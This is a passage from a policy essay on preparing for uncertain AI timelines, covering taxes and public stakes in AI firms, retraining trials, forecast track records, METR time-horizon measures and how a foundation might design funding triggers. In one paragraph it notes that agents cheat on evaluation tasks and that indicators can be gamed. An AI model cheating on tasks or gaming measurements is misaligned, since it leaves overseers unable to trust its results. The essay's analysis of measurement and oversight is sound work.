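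Revenue from other taxes would fall less if wages fell. A tax on consumption collects money whether people live on wages, profits or a public dividend, though it takes a larger share of income from poor households unless the government gives some back. Taxes on profits more directly capture income that shifts from workers to companies, but companies can move profits abroad. Land can't move, which makes it attractive to tax, although landowners may vote against governments that tax it. Countries that lack a general consumption tax, like the US, would need several years to set one up. They could start with a low rate and raise it only if wages fell.

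Public ownership is another way to share the gains. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, since 1982. A fund built from savings takes a long time to grow. If the US put in 1% of its output every year, about $300 billion, and earned 5% after inflation, it would have roughly $3.8 trillion after ten years. Paying out 3% of the fund would then give each resident about $330 a year, compared with $54 after two years.

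Shares in AI companies would work more like insurance, because their value should rise most in the same circumstances that hurt workers most. Suppose the government held a tenth of companies worth $10 trillion in total. If the stake paid out 3% a year, each resident would receive about $90 annually. If the companies took over most paid work and became twenty times as valuable, each resident would receive about $1,800. That is still not enough to live on, so the government would need a much larger stake or new taxes to supplement it. It would also pay far less for the stake if it bought before the companies rose in value.

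The government would then profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated reactors. A separate fund with no say in regulation would reduce the conflict but not remove it. In countries without large AI companies, call-centre workers and programmers could lose income to firms that pay tax elsewhere. A government with savings can buy foreign stakes, as Norway has through its oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but most poor countries don't have such savings.

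### When nobody knows which skills will last

Confident advice about which skills to learn has a poor record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. A decade later, many hospitals could not find enough radiologists. Governments and charities spent the 2010s urging young people to learn to code, and software development is now one of the occupations where beginners are struggling most.

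This is a strong argument against long courses chosen from a forecast, but a weaker one against short courses chosen from current vacancies. Per Scholas raised earnings by $42,000 per person over ten years, an average of $4,200 a year, so its $8,000 course paid for itself in about two years. Project QUEST costs $14,400 and takes nearly two years. Its participants eventually gained $6,000 a year. Even if they had gained that much from the day they finished, recovering the cost would have taken about four and a half years from enrolment. If the skills taught became worthless three years after enrolment, the Per Scholas course would still have recovered its cost, but Project QUEST would not.

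Officials can build training capacity early and decide later which subjects to teach. Advisers, links with employers and reliable records of who found work would be useful whether the growing industry turned out to be elderly care or electrical work. Income support doesn't require forecasting which skills will be needed, though each kind has limits. The times below are rough guesses.

| Measure | Needs a forecast of skills | If work disappears gradually | If most jobs go at once | Time to build |
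|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry training | For a few years ahead | Works well with good providers | Fails, because there are no vacancies | Several years for each good provider |
| Wage insurance | No | Helps people accept a lower-paid job | Fails, because it pays only those who find work | One or two years |
| Unemployment insurance with automatic extensions | No | Works, except for people never hired | Helps briefly, until benefits end or the payroll taxes behind them dry up | Months for the law and several years for the computers |
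| Cash for everyone, from taxes that don't depend on wages | No | Costs a lot to reach the few who need it | Works if the government can tax the new income | One or two years for payments and longer for the taxes |
| Public stakes in AI companies | No | Pays little | Pays most, if the companies prosper | Decades from savings, or a few years if companies hand over shares |

Most of the measures that work best in a gradual transition fail in a sudden one. Governments can't tell which kind they will face, but they don't have to pay in full for both today. They can keep a payment system that reaches every adult and a low-rate consumption tax in reserve at little cost, and could expand either within months.

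Trials of support for workers need to start early because their results take years. MDRC enrolled people in its trial of the WorkAdvance training program between 2011 and 2013, and the ten-year results appeared in 2025. A trial of retraining and wage insurance for mid-career office workers that began enrolling in 2027 would have five-year results in about 2033, early enough to be useful if capable agents take another decade. If it began in 2032, governments would have to choose between retraining and wage insurance without knowing whether either works for the people who need it.

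## Avoiding complacency if agents arrive early

Most forecasts about AI in 2025 underestimated its progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed about 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

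| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that agents complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
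| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but his forecasts for both tests were still far too low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, going from 10% to 20% is no bigger a step than going from 2% to 4%.

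He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. People underestimated what the models would be able to do, but not how fast the economy would change.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved it about a year and a half earlier.

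| Forecast made in | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers | 2027 to 2028, according to the group's model |
| December 2025 | Roughly the same | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Same as December | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI replaces the company's researchers too | 2027 |

The December change came mainly from a better model of how much AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence. A ministry that postponed its plans because of it would have been reacting mainly to a modelling change, in the same month that Karpathy began handing agents most of his coding. The April change came largely from evidence. Agents were improving faster than the forecasters had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the ability needed.

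Many other forecasts set dates that were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, his first date will have been 20 years too early and his second ten years too late.

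Recent forecasts have also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that *AI 2027* predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. People who plan for a slow decade therefore can't assume that forecasts err in a consistent direction. They need plans that would still work if agents arrived several years earlier or later than expected.

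### How the extra years disappear

Governments tend to cut spending on a danger after a quiet period. After the attacks of 2001, the United States expanded a grant programme that helps states prepare for health emergencies. Its budget fell from $939 million in 2003 to $675 million in 2020, a fall of roughly half after inflation. A similar programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020. The state programme shrank by an average of only about 2% a year before inflation, so it would have been hard to identify the year in which the country became unprepared.

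A year without capable agents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that capable agents will arrive in the next five years, spread evenly at 10% a year, and a 50% chance that they will take ten years. After four years without them, the funder should lower the chance of an early arrival from 50% to 17%. But all of that 17% falls in the fifth year, so the chance that agents arrive in the coming year is higher than it was at the start.

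Deadlines also slip. If every annual review of a ten-year project moves the finishing date back by four months, the team gets only eight months closer each year and takes 15 years, without ever having to announce a delay of more than four months. In 2005 Congress required Americans to show a more secure kind of identity card for domestic flights from May 2008. Enforcement began in May 2025, after repeated postponements that had given people good reason to ignore each new date.

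Prevention can look like a false alarm when it works. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. American companies and public bodies spent about $100 billion on the problem, and when very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Some systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. But Italy and other countries that had done much less also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted, though nobody can say how much without a proper comparison.

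Defenders against AI misuse could keep their old systems for comparison when they upgrade. For example, a water company that replaces its control system could keep copies of the old and new systems on an isolated network and let testers attack both every year with the latest agents. If the agents break into the old system but not the new one, the company can show that the money it spent improved security. If they fail against both, it can spend less on security.

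People who warn about AI can also lose their audience when a named year passes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 correction by the AI Futures Project, which explained that, contrary to media reports, it had never been confident about 2027.

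The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so its credibility would suffer more if the year passed without one. Even an event correctly given a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. Officials can protect themselves by publishing the chance of arrival for each year and saying in advance what they would conclude if the year passed without one.

### Choosing what to measure

A trigger is an event that sets off an action agreed in advance. Building one means choosing an indicator, setting a threshold, naming who will act, and then preparing and rehearsing the action.

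The best-known indicator is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which means growth of eightfold a year.

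The horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because somebody who already knew the project would be quicker. A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. In METR's early results, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the same curve holds at longer horizons, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

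In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress, so this error matters less for planning than it sounds.

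Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend should give less weight to the years when models were improving within the easier range.

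Agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work followed the benchmark trend with a delay, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months, but Naam finds that the internal horizons are also growing more slowly.

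Models' judgement also lags behind their benchmark results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Planners would probably act too early if they watched only the benchmark, and might act too late if they waited for good judgement. Success on real tasks inside an AI company falls between these two signals and is more relevant, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the later dates forward.

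### A worked example

OpenAI now publishes how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

A foundation might mostly fund ten-year projects but keep $30 million in reserve in case capable agents arrive early. The reserve would fund independent teams to test agents for dangerous behaviour. These teams would need nine months to hire staff and produce results. The foundation would treat 90% success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks as a rough sign that capable agents are close.

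The first step is to estimate when agents will reach a 90% success rate. A percentage can't rise in a straight line forever, so it is better to extrapolate the odds (successes divided by failures). The odds rose from 0.15 (13% success) to 0.54 (35% success) in seven months, or about 20% a month. At that pace, they would reach 9 (90% success) about 15 months after October 2026, in January 2028.

A threshold of 80% would leave too little time. At this pace, agents would reach 80% in September 2027 and 90% about four months later, in January 2028, but the testing teams need nine months. If OpenAI published quarterly, the latest figure could also be four months old, allowing three months between reports and one to prepare them. The foundation therefore has to act 13 months before January 2028, around the end of 2026, when agents would be at only about 45%.

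Preparing now could give the foundation several more months of data before it commits the $30 million. If it chooses the teams now, signs contracts that take effect when the trigger fires, and pays each team to keep a list of people it could hire, the lead time might shrink from nine months to five. The threshold would then rise to about 63%, which agents would reach around May 2027. The early work would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars.

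All of this rests on two data points, so the foundation should check what happens if they are unrepresentative. If the odds grow half as fast, agents would reach 63% in November 2027 and 90% in May 2029. The trigger would then fire 18 months early instead of nine. That would waste some money, but the teams' work would still be useful.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed, so the rise in the success rate does not show how much the agents themselves improved. Its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involve writing code to serve models. If researchers went from handing over equal numbers of each to handing over four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the overall rate would rise from 52% to 68% even if the agents had not improved. The foundation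 should ask OpenAI for success rates by type of task and calculate the overall rate using the same mix of tasks each time.

It can then put the whole arrangement on one page:

| What happens | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks reaches 63%, with a fixed mix | The programme director, or a named deputy | Activates the contracts within 14 days, or publishes the reasons for not doing so |
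| OpenAI publishes no figure for six months | The same person | Treats the threshold as crossed unless other evidence clearly contradicts it |
| The figure stays below 50% for a year | The board | Moves half of the reserve into long projects |

Naming one person matters because a committee can always ask for another month of data. The requirement to publish reasons also means that doing nothing takes more explaining than acting, which reverses the usual incentive.

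OpenAI had to act on a trigger of its own in 2026. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how preliminary evidence on 7 August suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. OpenAI then restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved to other models, and this shift offset about 85% of the drop.

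The action itself was fast, presumably because the framework already set out what to do and the secure environments already existed. It also shows that a trigger meant to slow AI development must specify what happens to the computing power it frees, or researchers will use that computing power for something else.

A rehearsal helps only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about an imaginary flu that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Officials found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. They recorded this in a draft report in October, a few months before COVID-19 arrived. The foundation could rehearse in an afternoon by telling its staff that the figure had reached 63% and checking whether anyone could find the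 contracts. It should then set a date for repeating the parts that failed.

### Hidden models, gamed tests and moving thresholds

Public indicators cover only public models. METR cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable public models, since it may skip some releases. It also publishes results only once a model is public. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its products, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the internal horizon is twice the published one. Private access doesn't fully solve this, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

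OpenAI's figures are valuable because they come from inside the company. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly, but it has not promised a date for its next update. The six-month rule in the table is meant for this case, because otherwise a company could disable the trigger by not publishing updates.

Indicators also get easier to manipulate once money depends on them. METR has to use automated searches and human reviewers to check its runs for agents that cheat on the tasks. OpenAI uses an AI system to judge whether its agents succeeded. A company could give its agents harder work to avoid a trigger, or easier work to impress investors.

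Using several indicators can reduce both false alarms and missed arrivals. Suppose each of three indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the arrival of capable agents. If the foundation acts when at least two signal an arrival, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3% and the chance of a miss to about 10%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but they are partly correlated because all the tests use the same models. It would help to combine measures that fail in different ways, such as METR's benchmark, OpenAI's internal tasks and the judgement of employers who pay for the work.

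Sometimes the measure changes while the threshold stays the same. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. A trigger set at five hours would have fired even though the model was the same. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the enlarged set, so it might never have been clear whether a model had reached a trigger set at 40 hours. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so such changes will probably continue.

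Definitions can matter even more. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If OpenAI started counting those tasks as successes in its published rate, the rate could more than double immediately. Whenever a method changes, the foundation should insist on seeing results from the old and new methods side by side for at least two reports.

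The people who set a threshold may move it when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There can be good reasons to change a threshold. Kokotajlo, for example, had thought that automating coding would require a three-year horizon, then lowered this to one year, and he announced and explained the change. A simple protection is to let people lower a threshold at any time but delay any increase by six months.

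### Something usable after one year and after three

Triggers help with unspent money. Long projects already under way need a different protection, because a trigger can't make a ten-year project finish in two. Funders should require each project to deliver something usable after one year and again after three. Someone outside the project should be able to act on it even if the work stopped that day, so a progress report doesn't count.

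| Ten-year project | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty on AI chips | A hotline and an agreed definition of a chip | A trial inspection of one data centre in each country |
| A theory of agency | Precise statements of the main problems | A method that works on one small trained network, or good evidence that it can't |
| An auditing profession | A published test method and ten people who can use it | Pilot audits of several companies |
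| New industrial equipment | Unnecessary connections removed and manual operation rehearsed | New controllers at the most exposed sites |
| A trial of retraining | Records of which employers hire the trainees | Early earnings of the first groups |

Producing these early results takes effort away from the final one. Suppose a project would be worth 100 units after ten years, and that the extra work delays this to year eleven but provides 10 of those units after one year and a total of 30 after three. If agents have a 10% chance of arriving in each remaining year, the original plan has an expected value of 35 and the staged one about 46. With a 3% chance each year, the values are 74 and 78. Staging is therefore worthwhile even for people who think an early arrival is unlikely, provided the early results are useful.

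The rule that projects must produce something every year suits some of them badly. A mathematician working under it may choose easier problems, which would waste the extra time a slow decade provides. Funders could exempt a small share of their budget, perhaps a tenth, to support work that has no useful intermediate results.

### Policies for any timeline

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has tried to find policies that are worth having whenever powerful AI arrives. Clark, in *Import AI 405*, lists four that he had advocated and calls "no regret" actions:

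- Build up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI.
- Help governments monitor how AI is changing the economy.
- Invest in chip manufacturing and electricity generation.
- Improve security at the leading AI companies.

Of these, evaluators, economic statistics and better security do well on the four tests. All three take years to build, stay useful when the models change and help from the start. Investment in chips and power also takes a long time, but it may bring dangerous AI closer, so anyone who thinks the world needs a slower pace could regret it a great deal. The investment would also benefit Clark's company.

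In 2025, Clark himself asked whether these measures would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". An early arrival might call for much stricter security, compulsory outside testing before release, and public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. He worries about the downsides of each if powerful systems take much longer to arrive. Strict security makes laboratories unpleasant to work in, compulsory testing slows companies down and may provoke a political backlash, and demonstrating a danger that never appears makes people less willing to listen next time.

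Governments can prepare these measures now without adopting them in full. A parliament could pass a testing law that takes effect only when two of three indicators cross their thresholds, and the government could train testers in the meantime. AI companies could build secure facilities and move only their most dangerous models into them, as OpenAI did with Astra. Public demonstrations are harder to hold in reserve, but researchers could first show officials the evidence privately, which would put less of the researchers' credibility at risk and reveal less to criminals.

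Focusing on early arrival can lead to the opposite mistake, and Ord warns people who work on AI against ruling out everything that takes a long time to pay off. When he started *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, he wasn't sure he should write it because he thought human-level AI might be too close. He often meets people who say the book inspired them to work on those threats. He describes the work as a race that might be "a sprint or a marathon", with no time to waste in either case.

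His warning is especially relevant after the forecasts of November 2026, which could persuade funders to cancel long projects all at once. A student who began a five-year doctorate in AI safety in April 2025 would have seen the AI Futures Project move its dates later in December 2025, then earlier in both April and November 2026. If she had left or re-enrolled with each revision, she would have learned very little. Funders could avoid disrupting their grantees' work in this way by using triggers only for reserves and new grants, and by promising existing long projects their money as long as they deliver their one-year and three-year results.
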